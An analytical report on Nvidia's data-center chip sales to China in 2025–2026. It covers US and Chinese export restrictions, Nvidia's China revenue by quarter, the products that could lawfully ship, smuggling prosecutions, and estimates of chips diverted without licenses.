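The Chinese government has given two official reasons for its actions against Nvidia: security and competition law. Nvidia attributes the security questions about the H20 to bills in the US Congress that would require tracking or other special features in exported chips, and it denies that its GPUs contain built-in vulnerabilities. The competition case concerns Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, which China approved on conditions about supplying Chinese customers. China's antitrust regulator has preliminarily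 found that Nvidia broke those conditions by selling China weaker products, which Nvidia did to comply with American export rules.

Industrial policy is a third motive, and probably the most important. In early September 2026, the industry ministry's five-year plan for the information and communications sector called for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 or more accelerators, and for more work to adapt them to domestic chips, 东方财富网 reports. The plan came too late to affect first-half shipments, but it continues a policy that was already shaping purchases. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese designs, according to ABC News.

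### The dispute over the controls

The US government has defended both tightening and relaxing its export controls on grounds of national security. In April 2025 it was concerned about supercomputers, while in January 2026 it argued that limited sales would strengthen American technology. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions in the rule are meant to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States. Trump also gave economic reasons, including jobs, manufacturing and benefits for taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

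Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the controls shut it out, and that Chinese competitors have since become "giants". He accepts that national security comes first but wants American companies to compete and export as much as possible. Nvidia adds in its filings that developers write programs for the chips they can get, so if Huawei supplies most of China, it will also have more software and more developers when it competes abroad.

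Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power, and that Nvidia would be supplying it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, objected to the H20 licenses in July 2025, arguing that the chip was far better than China's own chips and would speed up the country's AI development. Supporters also point out that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. In that case, Huawei could immediately fill few of the sales Nvidia loses to the controls, and imported Nvidia chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of displacing Huawei chips.

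The evidence from 2026 favors this reply in the short run. Huawei was selling everything it could produce, and Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. China's refusal of the H20 and most H200s also weakens Huang's argument, because US permission to sell them did not bring the market back. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already said China was "rejecting" the H200. Huang could answer that years of US controls had led China to avoid depending on American chips. But China's campaign for its own semiconductor industry began well before the 2022 controls on AI chips, so those controls can't be the only cause.

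Huang's case is stronger over the longer term. 东方财富网 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese suppliers will meet 45% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2026, 68% in 2027 and 95% in 2030, as domestic production of advanced chips and fast memory improves. If production no longer limits Chinese suppliers, the controls will protect Huawei from competition with Nvidia. Nvidia's software advantage may also be shrinking. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, says that leading AI laboratories care less about Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, than they did two years ago. He has an interest in saying so, but the AI company DeepSeek released software components for Huawei's Ascend chips in late September. The main disagreement is over how much of this progress would have happened without the controls, which sales figures can't show.

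### Changes since June 2026

The legal position changed little between the end of June and early December. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia still described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-center computing market. Its outlook for the quarter ending in January 2027 again assumes no data-center computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

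Future US rules remain uncertain. The January proclamation required the commerce secretary to report on the market for data-center chips by July 1, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. As of August, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which could stop cloud providers from renting computing power to companies with Chinese parents, a lawful alternative to importing the chips. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December 1 Congress was questioning Huang on subjects that included export controls.

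### Products that could lawfully have shipped in volume

The table shows which Nvidia products could be shipped to China between January and June 2026. All the TPP figures except the RTX Pro 6000D's are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Product | Memory | TPP | US rules | Chinese restrictions | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | about 2,370 | License required; some granted from August 2025 | Government restricted sales | No new supply from Nvidia by April; older stock possible |
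| H200 | 141 GB | about 15,800 | License required; small amounts from February 2026 | Government restricted sales | None until at least mid-May, then few |
| B200 | up to 192 GB | about 36,000 | License required; presumption of denial | No lawful US supply to admit | No lawful supply |
| B300 | up to 288 GB | over 50,000 | License required; presumption of denial | No lawful US supply to admit | No lawful supply |
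| RTX Pro 6000D | 84 GB (reported) | below 4,800 (inferred) | Designed to need no license | Reported order to large companies not to buy | Uncertain |
| L20 | 48 GB | about 1,910 | No license needed | No published ban; reported limits on state-funded sites | Older product; volume unknown |
| RTX 5090D V2 (gaming) | 24 GB | about 4,750 | No license needed | No published ban | Nvidia was shipping gaming cards, but did not name models |
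| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB | about 6,700 | License required | No lawful US supply to admit | No ordinary lawful supply |

Press reports that Blackwell chips are not allowed into China refer to data-center models such as the B200 and B300. The RTX Pro 6000D and RTX 5090D V2 also belong to the Blackwell generation, but they have less processing power and use the slower memory found in graphics cards.

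Gaming and workstation cards had the clearest legal route to China. Nvidia reported that at the end of April it could ship gaming and workstation GPUs that were not under export controls to China, and its next filing has the same statement for the end of July. It gave no unit numbers in either filing. A gaming card can run AI models in a server, although Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers generally forbids use in data centers. Buyers often install such cards themselves, and an IDC count based on server sales would miss those cards.

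There is a stronger case for counting the RTX Pro 6000D as a data-center accelerator. It has enough memory for many inference jobs, and manufacturers can sell it preinstalled in servers. US rules would have allowed large shipments. The main doubt is whether enough Chinese buyers ignored the reported September 2025 order, never received it, or obtained an exception. Nvidia's statement that workstation GPUs could still ship is consistent with substantial sales of the card but does not confirm them.

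The L20 could also have entered China in large numbers without a US license, subject to the reported Chinese limits on foreign chips. It is a generation older than Blackwell, so its supply in 2026 depended on Nvidia's remaining production and distributors' stock. Server makers could also have delivered H20s that reached China before the April 2025 order, but after more than a year, that stock is unlikely to have supplied a large part of 678,000 units.

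## Nvidia's accounts: what China brought in

Nvidia received $12.43 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong in the first half of its fiscal 2027, from January 26 to July 26, 2026. That was 9% less than a year earlier, although IDC's count of Nvidia accelerators fell 44% over nearly the same period. Licensed H200s made up less than $0.9 billion of the total.

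The annual figures below come from *Segment Information*. The quarterly ones come from Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026, or from subtraction.

| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.33 billion | $60.92 billion | 20.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.05 billion | $130.50 billion | 19.2% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.68 billion | $215.94 billion | 9.1% |
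| *First quarter (to April 27, 2025)* | $9.66 billion (derived) | $44.06 billion | 21.9% |
| *Second quarter (to July 27, 2025)* | $3.99 billion | $46.74 billion | 8.5% |
| *Second half (to January 25, 2026)* | $6.03 billion (derived) | $125.13 billion | 4.8% |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter (to April 26, 2026) | $4.55 billion (derived) | $81.62 billion | 5.6% |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter (to July 26, 2026) | $7.88 billion | $96.22 billion | 8.2% |

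Revenue from China fell by more than half in the spring of 2025, after the US began requiring a license for the H20. It averaged about $3 billion a quarter in the second half of fiscal 2026 and then recovered, reaching $7.88 billion in the quarter to July 2026. That was 73% more than in the previous quarter and almost twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia does not explain the rise in its filing, and because of how the company assigns revenue to countries, the rise could have several causes.

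### What the headquarters basis includes and leaves out

Nvidia adopted the headquarters basis in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and recalculated its earlier figures. It had previously assigned each sale to the place where it billed the customer. The change raised its reported China revenue for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion, presumably because many Chinese groups buy through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. China figures published before the change therefore can't be compared directly with current ones.

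Nvidia's China figures depend on where its direct customers, often board makers, distributors or server manufacturers, are headquartered. If a cloud company buys its servers from a manufacturer, the cloud company's nationality doesn't affect the figures.

China's revenue covers everything Nvidia sells to Chinese direct customers:

- Accelerators, including the licensed H200s and any data-center cards that need no license.
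- Networking equipment, such as the switches, adapters and cables that connect servers.
- Gaming and workstation cards. Colorful, a board maker in Shenzhen, sells Nvidia gaming cards under its own brand.
- Automotive computers. The carmaker BYD, also based in Shenzhen, has used Nvidia processors in its cars.
- Equipment for use outside China. Lenovo has headquarters in Hong Kong and Beijing but sells computers and servers worldwide. If Nvidia classes it as Chinese, a workstation card in a Lenovo machine in Germany counts toward China's revenue.

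US license requirements also cover Chinese companies' data centers outside China, so little of the equipment they use there can be advanced accelerators. If a Chinese company rents computing power abroad instead, Nvidia's revenue comes from the operator or whoever built the operator's servers.

Nvidia records much of its revenue from products that reach China under other countries. If Dell or Supermicro sells a server in China, Nvidia's revenue from the cards inside counts as American, and if the Taiwanese company ASUS sells a gaming card in Shanghai, the revenue counts as Taiwanese. If a distributor in Singapore resells cards to Chinese buyers, Nvidia records a sale to a customer in Singapore. A card that later entered China without a license would also be recorded under the original customer's country. Nvidia could therefore have received full revenue for some of the accelerators in IDC's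 count without including it in the China figure.

The figures can also change when different companies place the orders. Revenue from direct customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 to $27.0 billion in the second, while revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Taiwanese manufacturers probably bought a larger share of the chips that went into servers for American cloud companies, since Taiwan's own demand for AI servers is very unlikely to have more than doubled in three months.

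A similar shift could have raised China's revenue. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a subsidiary of Taiwan's Hon Hai, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and builds AI servers for American cloud companies. Nvidia's filing does not identify its direct customers, so it is unclear whether Nvidia would count the subsidiary as Chinese or Taiwanese. If Nvidia counted it as Chinese, orders for American data centers could explain a large part of the $7.88 billion. This possibility is a reason not to take the increase as evidence that shipments to China recovered.

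### What the second-quarter revenue must have included

Nvidia reports worldwide revenue by product type and total revenue by country, but it doesn't break down each country's revenue by product type. Comparing the totals still puts some limits on what Chinese customers bought.

Since the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has split its sales into Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing covers gaming, personal computers, workstations, cars and other products outside the data center, and it brought in $7.20 billion worldwide in the quarter to July 2026. Chinese customers bought at least $6.99 billion of products other than licensed H200s. If these were all edge products, they would make up 97% of Edge Computing's worldwide sales. That is not credible, given how many gaming cards Nvidia sells through Taiwanese and American companies.

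If Chinese customers bought half of the edge products, which is probably an overestimate, they spent $3.6 billion on them. The remaining $3.4 billion or so would have gone to data-center products other than licensed H200s.

The increase from the previous quarter supports the same conclusion. Revenue from China rose by $3.33 billion. Licensed H200s account for less than $0.89 billion of this, and worldwide edge revenue rose by only $0.83 billion. Unless edge revenue outside China fell, at least $1.6 billion of the increase must have come from other data-center products.

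Nvidia nevertheless says it was unable to compete in China's market for data-center computing. This is compatible with the revenue figure, which is based on where customers have their headquarters, while Nvidia's statement is about the market inside China. Equipment for data centers outside China could explain the difference, as could networking products, which Nvidia counts as data-center revenue but not as computing.

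Cards that need no license are another possible source of the China revenue. Nvidia also reports revenue by two operating segments, and its Graphics segment includes gaming cards and RTX workstation cards. Graphics brought in $7.92 billion worldwide in the quarter to July, $0.72 billion more than all of Edge Computing, so at least $0.72 billion of Graphics revenue must be in the Data Center group. The same calculation gives about $0.70 billion for the quarter to April, while a year earlier Graphics revenue was smaller than edge revenue. This suggests that Nvidia was selling more graphics products for data centers, which could include RTX Pro cards for servers. But the figures are worldwide, and the excess could include software, so they don't show how many such cards went to China.

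### H20 revenue in the year-earlier figures

The comparison with fiscal 2026 is uneven because Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license for most of that year's first quarter, and sold hardly any there afterward.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | H20 revenue from China | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| First (to April 27, 2025) | $4.6 billion | The license requirement of April 9 stopped another $2.5 billion of shipments |
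| Second (to July 27, 2025) | None | Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere |
| Third (to October 26, 2025) | About $50 million | First sales under US licenses |
| Fourth (to January 25, 2026) | Little, if any (inferred) | Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling its stock |

Nvidia published the figures for the first two quarters with its results in May and August 2025. Game Industry Library reports that the $50 million is Nvidia's total under the new licenses up to November 2025.

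In the first quarter Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had committed to buy. The charge reduced Nvidia's profit but not its revenue. It should not be added to the lost sales, because it covers what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on the chips, while the lost sales are what customers would have paid for them. Without the charge, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, would have been about 71% for the quarter instead of 60.5%.

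H20s therefore made up as much as a third of Nvidia's $13.64 billion in revenue from China in the first half of fiscal 2026. If Nvidia sold all of them to direct customers based in China, its other revenue from China was about $9.0 billion. A year later, its revenue from China excluding licensed H200s was at least $11.5 billion, or 28% more. All of that growth came in the quarter to July 2026, as this other revenue was about 10% lower in the quarter to April than a year before.

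The 28% growth figure depends on that assumption about the H20s. If Nvidia sold some of them to Taiwanese or American server makers, that revenue was not in the China figure, so the other revenue in early fiscal 2026 was higher than $9.0 billion and the growth was smaller. If more than about $2.5 billion of H20 sales went through companies outside China, there may have been no growth. The safer conclusion is that Nvidia's revenue from China held up much better than its H20 business did.

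### Revenue from licensed H200s

Nvidia first earned revenue from licensed H200 shipments to China in the quarter to July 2026. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that these shipments made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, according to Nvidia's transcript of the call. Data-center revenue was $89.0 billion, so the shipments brought in less than $890 million, and possibly far less.

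In its quarterly filing, Nvidia applies the same limit to all Hopper data-center products it shipped to China. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so a late burst of H20 sales by Nvidia can't have added billions of dollars that quarter. The limit does not cover H20s that distributors or server makers already owned.

Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments in the first half of fiscal 2027, before the shipments. It had prepared to sell more chips than it could, as it had with the H20, but on a much smaller scale.

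Kress also said the H200 sales lowered the company's gross margin, which was 75% for the quarter. The 25% import tariff is probably a large part of the reason, since Nvidia could not pass any of it on to customers. A chip that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a 75% margin. If US customs charges the duty on the full $100, Nvidia's cost rises to $50 and its margin falls to 50%. The duty would be smaller if customs valued the chip at less than the selling price. The earlier charge raises the margin on any chips it covered, because Nvidia had already written off part of their cost.

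The lower margin on sales to China had little effect on Nvidia as a whole. Even $0.89 billion of sales at a 50% margin would lower the companywide margin by only about 0.2 percentage points. But the lower margin gives Nvidia less reason to send scarce components to China when other customers pay full price and their orders don't have to go through the United States for testing.

### What the guidance assumes

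Nvidia forecasts its revenue one quarter ahead. In August 2025 it left H20 shipments to China out of its forecast, and it has since excluded Chinese data-center computing more broadly, including in its May 2026 forecast for the quarter to July. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, repeated the assumption that August. The latest forecast, reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), is $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, and it also assumes no data-center computing revenue from China.

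Nvidia's exclusion of China from its forecast is a planning assumption, and actual sales can differ. The company assumed zero for the quarter to July 2026 and then shipped some H200s there. It has good reason to be cautious, because investors punish a missed forecast more than they reward a small surprise. Leaving China out also makes little difference to the forecast's accuracy. The 3% margin of error on the $130 billion forecast is $3.9 billion either way, more than four times the most that H200 sales to China could have brought in during the quarter to July.

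The assumption also covers only data center computing products. The forecast can still include Chinese revenue from gaming cards, workstation cards and networking equipment. It can also include revenue from cards that enter China inside other companies' servers, if Nvidia's customer is elsewhere and Nvidia does not class the sale as Chinese.

Nvidia has forecast no data-center computing revenue from China quarter after quarter. That would be odd if it were openly selling hundreds of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds to Chinese data centers, so the forecasts count against any explanation of the 678,000 units that relies on cheap server cards. The explanation could still hold if Nvidia classes the cards as workstation products, or sells them to board makers and distributors whose customers put them into servers. Nvidia says it could ship workstation GPUs to China, and it attributed the growth in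 worldwide edge revenue to strong sales of Blackwell workstations, while sales of consumer PCs slowed. IDC could count a card as a data-center accelerator even if Nvidia had sold it as a workstation card.

### Lost sales and Nvidia's growth

Nvidia's early estimates give the clearest idea of how much revenue it lost to the H20 restrictions. It could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the second. The total of $10.5 billion is more than twice what Nvidia sold in that period before the license requirement. Some of the demand may have been temporary, because Chinese companies that feared tighter controls had reason to buy early.

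Losing sales in China had little effect on Nvidia's growth. Total revenue rose 65% in fiscal 2026, to $215.9 billion. Revenue from China fell 21%, while revenue from all other customers rose 86%. In the first half of fiscal 2027, total revenue rose $87.0 billion from a year earlier, while revenue from China fell $1.2 billion.

The loss looks larger when measured by China's share of revenue. Chinese customers supplied 19.2% of revenue in fiscal 2025. If they had kept that share, and sales to everyone else had been what they actually were, Nvidia's revenue from China would have been about $27 billion higher in fiscal 2026 and about another $27 billion higher in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone. But this assumes that Chinese spending would have grown as fast as American spending, and that Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

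Jensen Huang made the best-known estimate of what an open Chinese market would be worth. On the August 2025 earnings call, he put the opportunity at about $50 billion for that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, and said one might expect it to grow by 50% a year. That would make it $75 billion in 2026, or about 18% of the $424 billion in revenue that Nvidia's results and latest outlook imply for fiscal 2027. Huang's figure is an estimate of the opportunity, not a forecast of Nvidia's sales, and he had an obvious interest in a high number while lobbying for permission to sell.

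On the same call, Kress gave a more modest forecast that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political conditions allowed. The company sold about $50 million. The large orders "never materialized", Kress said in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), and she blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The competition matters for any estimate of future sales because an agreement between the two governments would not remove it.

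Nvidia's July 2026 filing gives no dollar estimate for the reopening of the Chinese market. It says the lost opportunity and the benefit to competitors will materially harm Nvidia unless it can return with a data-center system that both the US and Chinese governments approve. The concern is mainly long-term. Kress had warned in November 2025 that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, Fortune (2025) reported. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Kress took over on an interim basis. The board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls to work more closely with the US government, according to 东方财富网.

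In the short term, a supply shortage limits what Nvidia could gain from reopening the Chinese market. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling the following year, but that Nvidia expected revenue to grow only about 70% in fiscal 2028 because it could not get enough supply. In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, partly because its suppliers were expanding. As long as other customers will buy everything Nvidia can make, a chip sold to China mostly replaces a sale elsewhere. Reopening the market would add the most revenue if Nvidia had stock that other customers did not want, as it did with the H20, or once supply had caught up with demand.

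## Court cases and investigations: chips that reached China without a license

About 280,000 controlled Nvidia chips reached China without a US license in 2025, according to the median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. At the same rate, about 140,000 more would have arrived in the first half of 2026, or about a fifth of IDC's 678,000. US prosecutors have documented only a small part of these shipments, and estimates of the rest depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

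### The prosecutions

The US Justice Department has brought at least six cases since August 2025. The table covers the five for which the quantity is known. The details come from the department's announcements, including *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) and *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and from accounts in Axios' *DOJ* (2025), OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*, and *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on verifying where chips are. Epoch AI compiled the chip counts.

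| Case | Products | Quantity | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | H100 | About 1,600 chips | October 2022 – July 2025 | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | H100, H200 | At least $160 million exported or attempted; 1,776 chips believed to have reached China | October 2024 – May 2025 | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; two more people charged |
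| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A100, H100, H200, ten supercomputers | $3.89 million; 400 A100s counted as diverted | Several years, to 2025 | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Super Micro employees, New York | Servers with Nvidia chips, about half of them B200s | $2.5 billion diverted, of which $510 million specifically traced to China | 2024–2025; the $510 million in April and May 2025 | Three people charged, March 2026 |
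| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | More than $300 million | At least partly since January 2025, when the RTX 5090 went on sale | Owner charged and arrested, October 2026 |

The Daily Signal reports that in the sixth case, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 and a court ordered one of them held without bail.

Only the Hao Global figures come from a case with a guilty plea. The $160 million in that case would buy about 5,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, far more than the 1,776 believed to have reached China. That total includes attempted exports, and the government seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation.

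The Super Micro case is by far the largest. When the indictment became public, one of the three defendants was a fugitive (The Washington Times, 2026). *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (Hart, 2026) mentions the conviction of a Super Micro contractor. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, which gives the price of $31,000 per chip. At that price, the $510 million that prosecutors traced to China in two months of 2025 would be about 16,000 chips. The indictment alleges that most of the servers in the whole scheme went to China, but gives no exact amount.

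*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) appears to use the smaller of these two figures, since $510 million plus the Hao Global, Janford and Earthmade amounts comes to $974 million. With the full $2.5 billion, the same four cases would total almost $3 billion.

Unit counts are even harder to estimate from dollar values in the Earthmade case, because the servers held both training chips and gaming cards. If each accelerator and its share of the server cost $31,000, $300 million would buy about 10,000. If most were gaming cards at $5,000 each, it would buy up to 60,000.

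Excluding Earthmade, prosecutors have specifically traced only about 20,000 chips to China or to smugglers supplying it. Most of the allegations remain unproven, but if they are true, this is a minimum for past years. It is a poor guide to the first half of 2026 because charges lag exports. The Super Micro charges came ten months after the $510 million of shipments, and the ALX charges came almost three years after the first alleged export.

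More recently, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be 576. The servers were bound for another place in Asia that officials did not name. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure that October. These cases are evidence of continuing attempts, but the seized chips don't add to the number that reached Chinese data centers.

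### Estimates of the total flow

Researchers have estimated the whole flow in three ways: by counting sellers in China, by scaling up known cases, and by comparing customs records.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the first method, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers that year, whose sales ranged from dozens of chips a month to a single order of 2,000. If 75 sellers each handled 1,600 chips a year, the total would be 120,000.

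Epoch AI combines this method with the second, which starts from known cases. It estimates that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit compares each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100, so a B200 counts as a little over two and an A100 as about a third. The estimate is close to IDC's 678,000 only by coincidence, because IDC counts physical units over six months, while Epoch AI measures computing capacity smuggled over several years.

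The alleged cases in Epoch AI's database add up to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that capacity comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed (a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia servers). Epoch AI assumes between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers. Using the middle of both ranges reduces the total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for inaccurate reports, using Epoch AI's median of 80% accuracy, lowers it further to about 150,000.

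Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. If the share is 25%, the true total is about 610,000. At 10% the total is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000. These rough results are close to Epoch AI's simulation of diverted chips, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, so Epoch AI chose its median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

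Several other estimates are available. Where a source gives only dollars, the table includes a rough conversion.

| Source | Period | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | Sellers multiplied by sales |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | Projection from the CNAS estimate |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | Known cases and sellers |
| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | about 24,000, from $1 billion (Epoch AI's conversion) | Sales contracts, company documents and interviews |
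| The Information | Not specified | 240,000, worth $7.5 billion | Two people who know a Megaspeed executive |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025 | about 100,000, from $3.2 billion (derived) | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | about 200,000–250,000, from $11 billion (derived) | Trade statistics and average server prices |

Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes the evidence behind the Financial Times figure. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) covers the report by The Information and notes that the 240,000 chips in that report may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

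The first three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS model and Epoch AI also based its count of sellers on it. If CNAS overestimated a typical seller's sales, all three estimates are probably too high.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that Chinese customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but differences in record-keeping can also cause such gaps. China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan, for example, records exports by the country it ships them to.

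Only one of these figures covers 2026. In *No Red Flags*, published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) value the trade at $11 billion or more and say that much of it is direct imports into China. The customs category also covers ordinary servers that need no license, but the average price in 2026 was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for a server without accelerators. Dividing $11 billion by those prices gives 24,000 to 31,000 servers, or about 200,000 to 250,000 accelerators at eight per server. The number would be lower if many of the servers were ordinary ones, and higher if chips also arrived by routes missing from the trade statistics. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimates, so outsiders can check only part of its work.

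### Could unlicensed chips explain the 678,000?

The trade figures suggest a flow similar to Epoch AI's estimate. If the $11 billion covers January to October 2026 and imports were steady, 120,000 to 150,000 accelerators would have arrived in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, halved to cover six months, has a median of 140,000 and a 90% range of about 55,000 to 375,000. The agreement gives both estimates some weak support, since both rest on assumptions that could be far off.

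Prosecutors and journalists exposed several large smuggling operations, which Epoch AI thinks may have reduced smuggling. But China's restrictions on the H20 and H200 left buyers with few legal sources of powerful Nvidia chips, which may have increased demand for smuggled ones. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s entered mainland China between December 2025 and November 2026.

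Even so, unlicensed chips are very unlikely to make up all or most of IDC's count. That would require smuggling 1.36 million chips a year, almost five times Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 and nearly twice the top of its range. A share of 10% to 30% is much more plausible, if IDC counted these chips at all.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that after the Super Micro charges, the company stressed "strict compliance" and said it was working with customers and the government. Nvidia also argues that smuggled systems are a bad investment because it services and supports only authorized products.

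The Megaspeed dispute is over about 50,000 Nvidia chips. The company imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang later said it had counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses, and that two of the eight data center operators on Nvidia's list of visits said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI should remove the 50,000 chips from its list, which would lower its estimate considerably.

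Critics say the indictments have disproved Huang's denial. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks cited the Super Micro case when they called for a freeze on Nvidia's export licenses. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the US Commerce Department has also announced license requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for some US-headquartered companies.

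The high prices that Chinese buyers pay are good evidence that the chips are useful to them. Epoch AI lists one lot of about 2,000 chips that sold for $103 million, about double the manufacturer's price of around $50 million. The chips also provide a lot of computing power for their number. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, more than twice the capacity of all the H20s China bought before the April 2025 license requirement.

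### Whether IDC would count these chips

A tracker based on manufacturers' sales would probably miss most of these servers, because their first buyers were outside China. Even Nvidia could not at first find 50,000 chips it was looking for, so a research firm is unlikely to have tracked them. Servers from a small assembler such as Earthmade would be especially easy to miss.

Smuggled chips leave traces in China, where selling them is legal. Sellers advertise openly, and analysts could interview them or their customers. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington research group, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, but cautioned that its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Chinese financing filings describe banned Nvidia servers rented by Moonshot AI, though the company disputes them. Customs statistics show the value and number of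 imported servers, but don't identify the chips inside.

IDC might therefore have included some unlicensed chips through surveys of buyers, but probably missed many. If it missed all of them, and 140,000 arrived in the first half of both 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's true decline would be 39% instead of 44%. If IDC counted all 140,000 in 2026, about 540,000 of the 678,000 accelerators would still have to be licensed chips, older stock or cards that needed no license.

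## Other counts: why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from zero, according to Jensen Huang, to 34%, IDC's count for the first half of the year. Most of the spread arises because the figures measure different things. Some estimates do conflict, though, and a few that look independent are copies of one another.

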